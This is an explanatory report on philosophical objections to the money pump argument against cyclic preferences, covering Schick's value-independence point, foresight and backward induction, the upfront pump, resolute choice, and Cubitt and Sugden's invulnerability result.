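# Objections to the money pump argument: Schick, Cubitt and Sugden, and others

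## The money pump argument and what it assumes

The money pump argument is an argument in decision theory, the study of how people ought to choose given what they want and believe. It concludes that preferences running in a circle are irrational. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will agree, one at a time, to trades that return her to where she started, but with less money. Philosophers and economists use the argument to defend expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, which rules out such preferences. The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a person who foresees where the trades lead can refuse them. The economists Cubitt and Sugden (2001) showed in *On money pumps* that behaviour can violate every standard consistency requirement without being vulnerable to a money pump.

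### Preferences that run in a circle

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar, to limit her intake. But she can tell one lump from three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. If A, B and C are the cups with one, two and three lumps, and X ≻ Y means that she strictly prefers X to Y, then A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

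A person weakly prefers X to Y when she likes X at least as much as Y. If she also likes Y at least as much as X, she is indifferent between them, written X ~ Y; if she does not, her preference for X is strict. Transitivity requires that anyone who weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z also weakly prefers X to Z. The coffee drinker violates transitivity because she weakly prefers A to B and B to C, but not A to C.

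Such cycles can arise without confused thinking. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz describes someone who ranks a hundred options by each of a hundred criteria. Of any two options, she prefers the one that ranks higher on most criteria. He arranges the rankings so that the second option beats the first by ninety-nine criteria to one, the third beats the second by the same margin, and so on up to the hundredth. The first option then beats the hundredth, again by ninety-nine to one.

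### The professor and the three contracts

The argument first appeared in print in Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes's *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955). A department head offers Mr. S. three jobs: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). Mr. S. has three preferences that each look sensible on their own. He prefers A to B and B to C because the extra prestige outweighs $500 in each case. He prefers C to A because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the difference in rank.

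Davidson and colleagues first object to Mr. S.'s preferences without any money changing hands. They say a rational choice picks an option to which the chooser prefers no other, but whichever job Mr. S. takes, he prefers another. This is a serious worry, but Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, points out that preferences between pairs do not settle what a person prefers when all three options are available. Mr. S. might draw lots, or see C differently when he compares it with both of the others at once.

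The next scene made the paper famous. The department head, who knows Mr. S.'s preferences, lets him have the associate post rather than the assistant one "for a small consideration", and Mr. S. slips him $25. Mr. S. pays another $25 to become a full professor. The department head then calls him back to say he has just realised that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor, and that he can arrange this too. The story ends as he begins to state his condition. A note credits Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with the inspiration.

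They probably did not mean the argument to depend on the bribes. *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* (Piper 2014) treats the scene as an illustration of an inconsistency that would exist whether or not anybody paid, and Gustafsson also doubts that they set out to show a man paying for what he could have kept. The story does end before a third payment. But in the trades, unlike in the choice among three jobs, Mr. S. only ever chooses between two things. An exploiter therefore needs to know only his preferences between pairs, and Levy's way of avoiding the argument is not available.

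### The standard pump

Later writers gave the trades a cleaner form. Suppose Mr. S. already holds contract A. Let A− be the same contract with one dollar less, and suppose he would pay that dollar to have A rather than B, so that A ≻ A− ≻ B. The department head makes up to three offers, stopping if Mr. S. refuses one.

| Offer | Mr. S. gives up | He gets | Why he accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | C ≻ A |
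| 2 | C | B | B ≻ C |
| 3 | B | A− | A− ≻ B |

Each trade gives him something he prefers to what he had. At the end he has the professorship he started with and one dollar less, though he could have kept both the professorship and the dollar by turning down the first offer.

In the 1955 example, the department head charged Mr. S. for each move. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) observe in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that one payment is enough. This also makes the set-up less demanding, since Mr. S.'s preferences need not stay the same as his payments add up. It doesn't matter that a dollar is a trivial loss, because for Gustafsson, paying anything at all for something he could have had for nothing signals irrationality.

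The argument makes two background assumptions that are easy to miss. The first is that a suitable A− exists. Gustafsson's defence is that anyone who strictly prefers A to B does so by some margin, so there must be a price, perhaps a tiny one, that she would pay. If even the smallest coin is too much, the exploiter can ask for a small chance of a coin. Without this assumption, Mr. S. could escape by never being willing to pay for anything. The second is that Mr. S. prefers C to A−, which is presumably true since he prefers C to A. The table doesn't depend on this second assumption, but it matters once he looks ahead.

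The other assumption is that his preferences stay the same throughout. If he changes his mind about A and C halfway through, his choices are not evidence of a cycle. Davidson and colleagues saw this and proposed treating a preference as a disposition that lasts over a period, and single choices as only evidence of it.

### Two claims and four premises

Rabinowicz separates two claims that the story conflates. *Exploitability* is the claim that someone can use a person with cyclic preferences as a money pump, leading her through paid exchanges back to what she had at the start. *Irrationality* is the claim that this vulnerability shows her preferences to be irrational. Rabinowicz thinks that even people with foresight can be exploited this way, but he denies that this by itself shows they are irrational.

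Whether Exploitability holds depends partly on how Mr. S. deliberates. In the table he is a myopic chooser, who judges each offer as if it were the only one he would ever get. The usual alternative is backward induction, in which he starts with the last choice he might face, predicts what he would do there, uses that prediction to decide what he would do at the choice before it, and so on back to the present. When the department head offers B for C, a myopic Mr. S. compares B with C. If he uses backward induction, he first asks what he would do if he held B when the third offer came. To reason this way, he must trust himself to choose rationally later.

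The argument must also assume that Mr. S. knows what offers are coming. People with impeccable preferences often lose money to those who are better informed. So, as Rabinowicz argues, a loss is evidence against Mr. S.'s preferences only if he knows at least as much about the coming offers as the department head does.

The critics have gone after four premises, of which only the last concerns Irrationality.

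1. Mr. S. values each deal on its own. What a swap is worth to him does not depend on the other swaps he has made. Schick calls this value independence. Without it, the fact that Mr. S. would trade C for B on an ordinary day does not guarantee that he will do so just after trading A for C.
2. He does not act on what he foresees. The table gives his reason for accepting each offer, and none of those reasons mentions a later offer.
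3. Past options do not matter. By the third offer he has given up his free hold on A, and he compares only B with A−. The principle behind this is separability: what it is rational to choose now depends only on what can still be reached. Someone who rejects it may let a plan he made at the outset, or the memory of what he once held, count against taking A−.
4. Exploitability shows irrationality. Gustafsson breaks this step in two. It is irrational knowingly to pay for what one could have kept for free. And if some combination of preferences would force a person into irrationality in any possible situation, that combination is irrational in every situation, because being rational should not be a matter of luck. On this view it is no defence that corrupt department heads with perfect information are rare.

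### Breaches of transitivity without a cycle

Even if all four premises hold, the money pump applies directly only to cycles of strict preference, and transitivity also rules out other patterns. Suppose the coffee drinker stops worrying about sugar and cares only about taste. She is now indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but she still prefers C to A (A ~ B ~ C ≻ A). This violates transitivity, which requires her to like A at least as much as C. However, the standard pump does not work on her. She will swap A for C, but then she has no reason to swap C for B, let alone pay a dollar to swap B for A, which she likes no better.

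Davidson and colleagues made the transitivity of indifference a separate axiom and gave it its own defence. They say that a man who thinks the neighbouring items in a series equivalent will exchange the first for the last by swapping each item for the next, which is inconsistent with his believing the first to be better. But indifference permits a swap without requiring it, so he can stop at any point, and an exploiter cannot count on him to go on.

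In 2010 Gustafsson proposed repairing the argument by offering the coffee drinker gambles instead of cups. The gambles depend on three events, exactly one of which will happen. Each event has a positive probability that does not depend on what she chooses. The gambles pay out as follows.

| | E1 | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | C |
| G2 | B | C | A |
| G3 | C | A | B |

The repair rests on a dominance principle: if one gamble does at least as well as another whatever happens, and does better in some event with positive probability, a rational person strictly prefers it. She is indifferent between the outcomes of G1 and G2 in E1 and E2, but in E3 G1 gives her C and G2 gives her only A, so G1 ≻ G2. By the same reasoning, she prefers G2 to G3 because of E2, and G3 to G1 because of E1. Her preferences therefore form a strict cycle, G1 ≻ G2 ≻ G3 ≻ G1, and the exploiter can again take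 her money. The repair is ingenious because someone who doubts that indifference is transitive can still accept dominance.

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, does not dispute the principle either, but finds two problems in applying it. The milder one is that the agent herself must give the events positive probability, and the theorist cannot dictate her beliefs. If she gives E1 no chance at all, she loses her reason for preferring G3 to G1. Using a roulette wheel may not help, since she may not believe what she is told about it. Mongin calls the remaining ordering well behaved. That seems too generous, because she is now indifferent between G3 and G1, and G1 ≻ G2 ≻ G3 ~ G1 still violates transitivity. But there is no longer a strict cycle to exploit. How serious this problem is depends on the fourth premise. If it requires only that she would be exploited in some possible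 situation, Gustafsson can choose one in which she gives each event positive probability.

Mongin's deeper objection is that an agent's preferences may depend on which event happens. He imagines a rock climber who may climb Gran Paradiso (A, 4,061 metres), Monte Rosa (B, 4,633 metres) or Mont Blanc (C, 4,810 metres) next year. The three events are that the climber will be in excellent, mediocre or fair shape. In excellent shape he will find all three climbs equally dull, and in mediocre shape he will find them equally horrendous. He cares which climb he gets only if he is in fair shape, and even then he can tell two climbs apart only if they differ enough, so that A ~ B ~ C ≻ A. If the climbs are put into the table with fair shape as E3, G1 beats G2 because it gives him Mont Blanc where G2 gives him Gran Paradiso. Every other comparison is a tie. The result is one strict preference and two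 indifferences, the same pattern he started with.

The obvious response is to let a coloured wheel fix the events. Mongin answers that the climber would still be uncertain about his fitness. There are now nine states, each pairing a colour with a level of fitness, and "red" covers three of them in which his preferences differ. This answer is less convincing than the example, because Mongin allows that the climber's original preferences may already be averages over how fit he might turn out to be. If they are, and the colour tells him nothing about his fitness, the same averages should hold whichever colour comes up, and dominance seems to apply after all. In any case, Mongin concludes only that the extended argument is restricted in scope, not that it is invalid.

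Gustafsson's book also has a route that avoids gambles. Since the coffee drinker prefers C to A, she would still prefer a slightly worse C−, say three lumps for a cent, to A. She is indifferent between B and C, so the added cost of a cent should make her prefer B to C−. The same reasoning with a slightly worse B−, still better than C−, gives A ≻ B−, which completes the cycle A ≻ B− ≻ C− ≻ A. But the step from indifference to preference assumes a small instance of transitivity. Gustafsson concedes this, and gives the example of someone who is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and stays indifferent when Boston costs a dollar. He answers that someone with this kind of indifference is open to a different, more elaborate pump. That pump needs further premises, including a rule against moving to a later choice that could leave her worse off and could not leave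 her better off.

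## Schick's objection and the claim that one can refuse the trades

The standard pump works only if Mr. S. is still willing to pay for A at the third offer. In *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986), Schick asked why anyone should expect him to be, after he has already made two other trades. Schick was challenging the first of the four premises, value independence.

### Values that do not add up

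Schick defines the incremental value of X, given that one already has Y, as the difference X makes to the total:

v(X/Y) = v(X and Y) − v(Y)

The values of X and Y are independent when X is worth the same with or without Y, that is, when v(X/Y) = v(X). It follows that v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y). Many ordinary values are not independent. A second umbrella is worth little to someone who already has one, and a left glove is worth more to someone who has the matching right glove.

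Schick's point applies to Dutch books as well as money pumps. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable by itself, that together guarantee a loss. Philosophers use them to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Here is a simple one, with probabilities from Rabinowicz's *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*. Suppose a gambler thinks the red horse has a 1/2 probability of winning and the blue horse also has 1/2, but gives only 3/4 to one or the other winning. He will pay $2 for a ticket that pays $4 if red wins, and $2 for a similar ticket on blue. He will also sell, for $3, a ticket that pays $4 if either wins. If he makes all three deals with a bookie, he pays $4 and receives $3. The ticket payouts cancel whichever horse wins, so he loses $1.

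But the bookie has assumed that the blue ticket is still worth $2 to a gambler who has just bought the red one. The two tickets together pay exactly what the either-horse ticket pays, and the gambler values that ticket at $3. If he also values the pair at $3, the blue ticket adds only $1 to the red one, so he will pay no more than $1 for it and the bookie makes nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that a gambler can always avoid a sure loss by refusing to bet, but Schick's point is more interesting because it gives the gambler a reason to refuse.

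The money pump relies on the same adding up, spread over time. Suppose each of the three swaps (A for C, C for B, B for A) is worth a dollar to Mr. S. on a day when it is the only one on offer, and the department head charges fifty cents for the third. If the values are independent, the three swaps are worth three dollars together, even though they only return him to contract A. Schick replies that he "need not act as if he wore blinders". Someone who sees that the swaps lead back to A may decide that the third is worth nothing to him and keep his fifty cents.

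Schick concludes that either the preferences are incoherent or the values the agent sets on the offers are not independent. To use the pump to show that the preferences are incoherent, one has to rule out the possibility that the values are not independent. Schick did think that cyclic preferences are incoherent, but not because of the pump.

### Armendt's reply

Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, defends the Dutch book argument against Schick. He admits that the dollar value of several things together often differs from the sum of their separate dollar values. For example, someone with $2 can take a bus for $1 but would rather take a cab for $6. They would risk $1 to win $6 if a die shows six, and would accept the same bet on five. But they won't make both bets, because losing both would force them to walk.

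Armendt proposes measuring payoffs in value instead of dollars, so that the walk home counts as part of the loss. A critic who still says that a double loss is more than twice as bad as a single one should also object to doubling the stake on one bet at the same odds. That means giving up the assumption that a person's degree of belief corresponds to the same odds whatever the stakes. Armendt concludes that such a critic has rejected the conception of belief that the Dutch book argument starts from, rather than found a fallacy in the argument.

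Armendt does not offer this as a proof. It deals with bets that are worth less together than apart, and he concedes that it does not rule out the opposite case, such as when someone pays extra for one broad insurance policy instead of two narrow ones. It also does little to defend the money pump. Mr. S.'s swaps are worth less together than apart because they undo one another, not because of the size of the stakes. Armendt says in a note that the money pump is the better target for Schick, since its trades more clearly happen in sequence. He suggests that one might read it, like the Dutch book, as an illustration that takes stable preferences for granted.

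### Does Mr. S. still prefer A to B?

At the third offer, Mr. S. holds B and can have A for fifty cents. If he would refuse the trade however low the price, it is hard to see in what sense he still prefers A to B. On Gustafsson's view that every strict preference has some margin, such a refusal means that he does not prefer A to B.

Schick's own arithmetic gives the same answer. All three swaps leave Mr. S. with A, so together they are worth zero. If the third adds nothing to the first two, then the first two must also be worth zero. Those two swaps replace A with B, so Mr. S. must think B no worse than A, and his preferences are no longer cyclic. Gustafsson replies that people who escape by revising their preferences concede the argument. If Mr. S. has to give up his cyclic preferences to keep his money, his case does little to defend them.

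A better way to use Schick's definition is to let Mr. S. keep all three preferences and measure every value from where he started. The first swap is then worth $1. The first two together are worth −$1, because they leave him with B when he had A. So the second swap adds −$2 and the third adds $1. The values still aren't independent, but he should refuse the second swap.

Mr. S. would refuse to trade C for B, even though he prefers B, because accepting would lead to the third offer, which he would take, and so he would not end up with B. This excuses a refusal that otherwise looks odd.

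### Stopping at C

Mr. S. can apply this excuse systematically by backward induction. He solves the standard pump by starting at the bottom of the list and working up. As before, A− means A less the payment.

| Offer | If he accepts, he ends with | If he refuses, he ends with | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: B for A− | A− | B | Accept, since A− ≻ B |
| 2: C for B | A− | C | Refuse, since C ≻ A− |
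| 1: A for C | C | A | Accept, since C ≻ A |

He trades once and stops at C, which he prefers to A, and he has paid nothing. This depends on the assumption that he prefers C to A−. If he preferred A− to C, he would go through with the last two trades once he had begun, so he would refuse the first and keep A.

Rabinowicz shows that someone who reasons backward can avoid being exploited by any pump that ends at the first refusal, however many options or rounds it has. Such a person correctly predicts where accepting the first trade will lead, and accepts only if he prefers that outcome to what he already has. So he never finishes with something he likes less than what he started with.

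This is a stronger defence than the appeal to value independence, because Mr. S. keeps both his cyclic preferences and his money. Gustafsson (2024) grants in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable* that it stops the original pump. But it works because the department head goes away once Mr. S. refuses, and another exploiter need not leave after a refusal.

### An exploiter who comes back

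The pump that Rabinowicz published in 2000 has exactly three rounds. If Mr. S. refuses an offer, the department head repeats it in the next round. Mr. S.'s final position therefore depends only on how many trades he makes. He ends up with A if he makes none, C if he makes one, B if he makes two and A− if he makes three.

The agent will accept in the last round, because he prefers what he is offered to what he holds and no further offer can follow. Accepting in the second round therefore means one more trade in total than refusing. He accepts again, because each extra trade gets him something he likes better (C over A, B over C, A− over B). In the first round, accepting leads to three trades and A−, while refusing leads to two trades and B. He prefers A− to B, so he makes all three trades. He foresees all this and still ends up paying for the contract he held at the start. Rabinowicz proves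 the same result for cycles and series of any length, provided the payments are never large enough to reverse a preference.

If this reasoning is right, refusing the first offer is irrational. Yet to work out where refusing would lead, Mr. S. has to assume that he would choose rationally in the next two rounds, just after choosing irrationally. Gustafsson shows how Mr. S. could keep his money if he made a different forecast. Suppose he expects that if he accepted the first offer, he would then obstinately refuse B twice and finish with C, but that if he refused it, he would choose sensibly and finish with B. Since he prefers B to C, he should refuse. Accepting is then the irrational choice, so he can consistently expect to choose irrationally after it.

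Rabinowicz argued that in a short series this worry need not be serious, because someone who starts out confident in his own rationality can explain away a lapse or two as isolated mistakes. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, replies that this argument applies only to people who start out confident. He also says Rabinowicz was wrong to write that only the last choice comes after a violation of backward induction. That charge seems unfair, since Rabinowicz was writing about the standard pump, where the claim is true. But Dougherty is right about the repeated offers, where Mr. S. has two choices left after wrongly refusing the first.

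Dougherty's own pump requires no forecast. Jones has a pint of each of three ice creams, A, B and C. A seller offers her a second pint of C for her pint of A, then a second pint of B for one of her pints of C, and finally a pint of A for one of her pints of B plus a small payment. He makes every offer whether or not she accepted the earlier ones. If she accepts all three, she again has one pint of each, but less money.

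Suppose she is deciding about the first trade and will accept the other two. Refusing would leave her with two pints of A and one of B. Accepting would leave her with one pint of each, which she prefers because it replaces a pint of A with a pint of C. The same comparison favours accepting whatever she does later, so accepting is the dominant choice even if she expects to behave foolishly afterwards. Similar reasoning applies to the second and third trades.

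But the pump works only if Jones prefers C to A however much of each she already has. Dougherty admits that it doesn't work against someone whose preferences are cyclic over single pints but not once she holds two or more. The premise is close to the value independence that Schick questioned, so anyone persuaded by Schick has a reason to reject it. The pump also requires that Jones's choices not influence one another. If refusing the first trade would cause her to refuse the others, and accepting it would cause her to accept them, she should compare making all three trades with making none, and refuse.

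### Paying at the start

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid both problems by reversing the order of the offers and having the series end with an acceptance instead of a refusal. In this upfront pump, Mr. S. keeps A unless he accepts an offer. He reasons backward as follows.

| Offer | If he accepts, he ends with | If he refuses, he ends with | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: A for C | C | A | Accept, since C ≻ A |
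| 2: A for B | B | C | Accept, since B ≻ C |
| 1: A for A− | A− | B | Accept, since A− ≻ B |

Under the first offer, he pays a dollar and keeps the contract he already has. He accepts it, although he could have kept both the contract and the dollar by refusing three times.

The table still includes predictions about what he would do after refusing. However, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz prove by contradiction that he must accept. They assume only that he stays rational, and keeps expecting to be rational, at any point he can reach without choosing irrationally, so their proof doesn't require him to trust himself after an irrational choice.

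1. Suppose it is rational to refuse the first offer. Then Mr. S. is still rational, and still trusts himself, when the second offer comes.
2. Suppose it is also rational to refuse the second. Then he would take C at the third offer, and at the second he would know this. But then refusing the second offer gets him C when he could have had B, which he prefers. So refusing it is not rational after all, and he would accept B.
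3. At the first offer he can foresee this. Refusing gets him B and accepting gets him A−, which he prefers. So refusing the first offer is not rational, which contradicts the supposition in step 1.

Accepting might be irrational too, which would leave Mr. S. with no rational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz answer that it is consistent to suppose that accepting is rational. Mr. S. may well expect to end up with B if he refuses, and given that expectation, he does better to take A−.

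No such proof works for the repeated offers. Accepting the first of those leaves two more choices, and if accepting is irrational, he might not go on to A−. In the upfront pump he gets A− as soon as he accepts, however badly he might have chosen later. Rabinowicz had come close to this in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (2001), where someone with cyclic preferences passes up a sure gain. But passing up a gain doesn't earn anyone else money, and at the time Rabinowicz still thought that real exploitation needed the more demanding kind of trust.

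Schick's original objection also fails against the upfront pump, because Mr. S. makes only one deal and so, at each offer, has made no earlier deal that could affect its value. He might still object to paying for A when he could have kept it for free, but that objection relies on a finer description of the outcome or on a plan of refusing every offer. Gustafsson complains that this point has been slow to spread, citing Sergio Tenenbaum in 2020 and Johann Frick in 2022.

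The loss can be large. Suppose that, however much the contracts already cost, Mr. S. would always pay one cent more to have A instead of B, B instead of C, or C instead of A. The department head can then draw up a very long list of offers, which again ends when Mr. S. accepts one. The last offer is C for one cent, the one before it is B for two cents, the one before that is A for three cents, and so on. Mr. S. prefers each offer to the next, which costs a cent less. The list begins with A for $1,000,000.02, and he accepts. The list needs over a hundred million offers, though he hears only the first. This version also needs a much stronger assumption about his preferences, since a man facing ruin may stop caring about rank. But if he did, he would escape only the ruinous version and would still pay the dollar.

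Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, use a similarly weak assumption about trust against a different kind of preference. Someone averse to ambiguity prefers betting on an urn she knows to be half red to betting on either colour from an urn of unknown composition. Elga and Gustafsson prove, with some further assumptions about how she learns, that such a person will prefer some bet X to another bet Y, while knowing that once she learns whether some proposition is true, she will like Y at least as much as X, whatever the answer.

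Suppose she now holds X−, a slightly worse version of X. If she waits for the news, she will swap X− for Y. She currently prefers X−−, which is slightly worse than X−, to Y, so she accepts X−− to avoid the news. She could have kept X− by refusing every offer. As in the upfront pump, each choice she rationally makes ends the series. Elga and Gustafsson conclude that ambiguity aversion is irrational if vulnerability to money pumps is, and they leave open the many objections to the claim that such vulnerability is irrational.

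## Avoiding exploitation without consistent preferences: resolute choice, and Cubitt and Sugden

The upfront pump takes money from people who look ahead, but it still relies on separability, the premise that past options do not matter. Mr. S. prefers C to A, so the exploiter counts on him to swap A for C at the last offer.

But suppose he has resolved to keep A and would therefore turn down C. Then at the second offer he is choosing between B and A rather than B and C, so he refuses B. At the first offer he is choosing between A− and A, so he keeps his dollar. A single departure from separability, at the last offer, is enough to stop the pump. The same is true of the pump with repeated offers. If Mr. S. would refuse to swap B for A− in the last round, he ends up with B and pays nothing.

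*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question on the forum LessWrong, objects that separability means agents have no memory. That is a little too strong, because Mr. S. can remember everything that has happened and use it, for example, to predict the next offer. But under separability, he can't treat the fact that he once could have kept A as a reason to refuse A−.

### Resolute choice

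The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that people do better if they are resolute. Rabinowicz describes a resolute chooser as someone who looks at all the outcomes he could reach, picks one worth choosing from the whole set, and then follows the path to it. In the standard pump, the outcomes are A, B, C and A−. Mr. S. would not pick A− when A is available, so nobody pumps him.

This assumes that something in the set is worth choosing, which Davidson and colleagues denied in the case of the three jobs. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if its holder can still choose rationally from the whole set, and vicious if she can't. The person who ranks a hundred options by a hundred criteria may have a benign cycle, because she can regard all hundred as equally worth choosing. Someone with a vicious cycle can't be resolute, because she has no plan to stick to. McClennen avoids the problem by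 assuming there is always something worth choosing.

Suppose Mr. S. plans to stop at B, but the third offer is A−, which he prefers. McClennen says he turns it down because his commitment to the plan changes his evaluations, so that by then he thinks B better than A−. Gustafsson counts this as conceding the argument, since Mr. S. has escaped by revising his preferences. He adds that adopting a plan with this power would be an extra option at the first offer, which the original problem did not include. If someone insists on including it, one can give it a drawback large enough to make Mr. S. reject it. Gustafsson says the same about plans that leave a person unable to deviate, and he doubts that plans do this anyway.

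Rabinowicz disagrees that resoluteness changes the problem, because "a resolute agent is not a robot". Mr. S. carries out his plan through a series of decisions, and he could make any of them differently.

Mr. S. might also keep his preferences but act against one of them to follow his plan. Gustafsson considers this irrational. Mr. S. can reply that the plan gets him something better than he would have had without it. That may be a good reason to adopt a plan, but Gustafsson argues that it no longer applies by the time Mr. S. wants to deviate. His alternative to keeping the plan is then the option he prefers, not what would have happened if he had never made a plan.

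### Rationality one act at a time

Rabinowicz rejects resoluteness as a requirement for a different reason. He regards it as a kind of self-control, which varies from person to person and tends to be weaker over longer periods. It is good to have, but whether a decision is rational depends on the person's beliefs and values when he makes it. If Mr. S. knows he can't control his later choices, he should take that into account, but this lack of control doesn't make his present choice irrational.

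Rabinowicz compares him to a family. Suppose a couple jointly own A. The wife prefers C to A and A to B, and the husband prefers B to C. She swaps A for C, he swaps C for B, and she pays to swap B for A. The couple have lost money although neither has cyclic preferences. This requires the wife to be short-sighted, since she would refuse the first swap if she foresaw the other two. But the upfront pump works even if she has foresight. If she decides on the first and third offers and he decides on the second, she pays a dollar to keep A because he would otherwise take B, and neither of them has made a mistake.

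Gustafsson answers comparisons of this sort well in his reply to the philosopher Brian Hedden. Separate people get into such trouble because they want different things. Mr. S. wants the same things at every offer and knows what he has already done, so we would expect him to be able to coordinate with himself. The obvious way is to make a plan and keep to it, but Gustafsson thinks that would be irrational. He blames the preferences for leaving Mr. S. no rational way to coordinate.

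Rabinowicz himself proposes what he calls wise choice, which is to consider only the plans that one would actually carry out. If Mr. S. knows he would stick to a plan to keep A, he can adopt it. If he knows he would give in, he should reason backward, and he may end up paying.

This is enough for a defender of cyclic preferences. The fourth premise counts against preferences that force a person into irrationality. If keeping to a plan is merely permissible, nothing forces Mr. S. to pay, even if many people in his position would.

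### A rule with a memory

A person can also escape both pumps without making a plan. Suppose Mr. S. takes any trade he prefers, unless it leaves him with a worse version of something he has held. This rule, made up for this report as an illustration, has him judge each offer as it comes, without looking ahead.

| Pump | Offer 1 | Offer 2 | Offer 3 | He ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A for C: accept | C for B: accept | B for A−: refuse, since he has held A | B |
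| Upfront | A for A−: refuse, since he prefers A | A for B: refuse, since he prefers A | A for C: accept | C |

He pays nothing in either case. The rule breaks separability at the third offer of the standard pump. Someone with the same preferences who had started with B and never held A would take A−, but Mr. S. refuses it only because of his past. In the upfront pump, his memory makes no difference. He avoids paying there because he compares A− with the A he holds, not with the B he would get by reasoning backward.

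A drawback of the rule is that in the standard pump he ends up with B, although he prefers both A and A− to B. He can reply that he was choosing from all four outcomes, and that nobody who could have A would settle for A−. But he is then judging his last choice by the options he had at the start, and someone who accepts separability will reject that.

The rule also fails against a pump that Gustafsson designed for another policy, self-regulation, which the philosopher Arif Ahmed has defended. A self-regulating person avoids, where she can, any option that might lead to an outcome she would not have picked from the whole set. She turns down A− at the start of the upfront pump because she would never pick it with A available. Gustafsson replies that his proof that an agent must accept A− also applies to self-regulating people, and he has a pump that makes them pay.

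Suppose she holds a ticket that gives her A, B or C with equal probability, and that she would pay $2 to swap a contract for one she prefers. Before the draw, the exploiter offers to leave her alone for $1. If she refuses, then after the draw he offers to swap the contract she has won for the one she prefers to it, for $2.

| What she does | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her ticket and refuses everything | A | B | C |
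| Pays before the draw | A less $1 | B less $1 | C less $1 |
| Refuses, then swaps after the draw | C less $2 | A less $2 | B less $2 |

She knows that she will swap after the draw, so refusing leaves her with the same chances of each contract and $2 less. Paying $1 is better. Self-regulation doesn't help, because she must end up with one of these results, and she would not have picked either over keeping the ticket for free.

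Someone following the toy rule does even worse. He refuses to pay $1, because that would leave him with a worse version of his ticket. After the draw he pays $2, because he has never held the contract he is buying, only a chance of it. A resolute person could refuse both offers. So one may have to remember what one planned as well as what one has held.

### Cubitt and Sugden's result

Cubitt and Sugden ask whether, in general, money pump arguments justify the standard consistency assumptions about behaviour. They think the question had remained unresolved partly because nobody had a suitable framework for it. They present one and use it to formally define invulnerability to money pumps.

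Nobody can pump a person who refuses every trade, so invulnerability alone would be a weak test of rationality. Cubitt and Sugden also formulate a requirement of maximal opportunism. They show that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. This result is much stronger than anything the toy rule could show, since that rule protects Mr. S. from two particular pumps and fails against another.

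They also show that consistency is restored if behaviour is maximally opportunist and meets two further conditions. There is then a choice function that an ordering rationalises and that satisfies the sure-thing principle. A choice function specifies what a person would choose from each set of options. An ordering is a single ranking of all the options, with ties allowed, and it rationalises the choice function if she always chooses something ranked at least as high as anything else available. No such ranking fits Mr. S.'s choices between pairs of contracts, since he would swap whichever contract ranked highest for another.

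The sure-thing principle, which comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, applies to choices made under uncertainty. Suppose Mr. S. would prefer one job to another if he learned that the department was going to move, and also if he learned that it was staying put. Then he should prefer that job before he finds out.

Cubitt and Sugden show that behaviour can satisfy invulnerability and maximal opportunism without being consistent. So at least one of the two further conditions must require more than those two do, and someone who wants to derive consistency this way has to defend the extra conditions on other grounds.

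The upfront pump, published nineteen years later, does not refute this. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz derive the payment from cyclic preferences together with assumptions about how a rational person acts on them. Someone who would refuse C at the last offer because he had planned to keep A escapes their pump. He loses nothing, so they need some other reason to think his refusal irrational.

### Telling outcomes apart

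Mr. S. might deny that he is acting against his preferences. He could say that he prefers B to what the department head is selling at the third offer of the standard pump, which is A−-when-he-could-have-kept-A rather than plain A−.

Gustafsson objects that if people could describe outcomes as finely as they liked, no pattern of choice would count as inconsistent. But he accepts that some fine descriptions are legitimate. For example, someone may prefer staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Staying at home is cowardly if she turns down mountaineering to do it, but not if she turns down Rome. These are different outcomes, and once she separates them, her preferences no longer form a cycle.

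To decide which descriptions are legitimate, Gustafsson proposes that we treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. A person may rationally care about cowardice, but Gustafsson argues that Mr. S. must be indifferent to whether he could have kept A. By the third offer that chance is gone whatever he does, so it is a sunk cost. His earlier plan to keep A does not by itself give him a reason to distinguish the outcomes either.

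In the upfront pump, no cost has been sunk when the first offer comes. Gustafsson answers that Mr. S. can predict that he would take B at the second offer. Mr. S. therefore knows that he will not end up with A, and should treat its loss as a cost that will be sunk.

A defender of history-dependent choice can object that Gustafsson makes two claims that appear to conflict. He has to say that Mr. S. could have kept A for free in order to call the payment exploitation, but that Mr. S. would have lost A anyway in order to dismiss his objection to paying. Gustafsson can accept both claims, because a series of refusals leads to A and Mr. S.'s cyclic preferences stop him from making them. But the prediction that Mr. S. would take B already assumes that he does not care about keeping to a plan, which the defender disputes.

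The defender can also point out that the principle concerns more than consistency. Gustafsson acknowledges that restricting what people may care about departs from a purely formal decision theory. The money pump was attractive because it seemed to criticise Mr. S. by his own standards. Some people would rather lose a coat than buy it back from the man who tricked them out of it. They may be foolish, but showing this requires an argument about pride or fairness as well as one about cycles.

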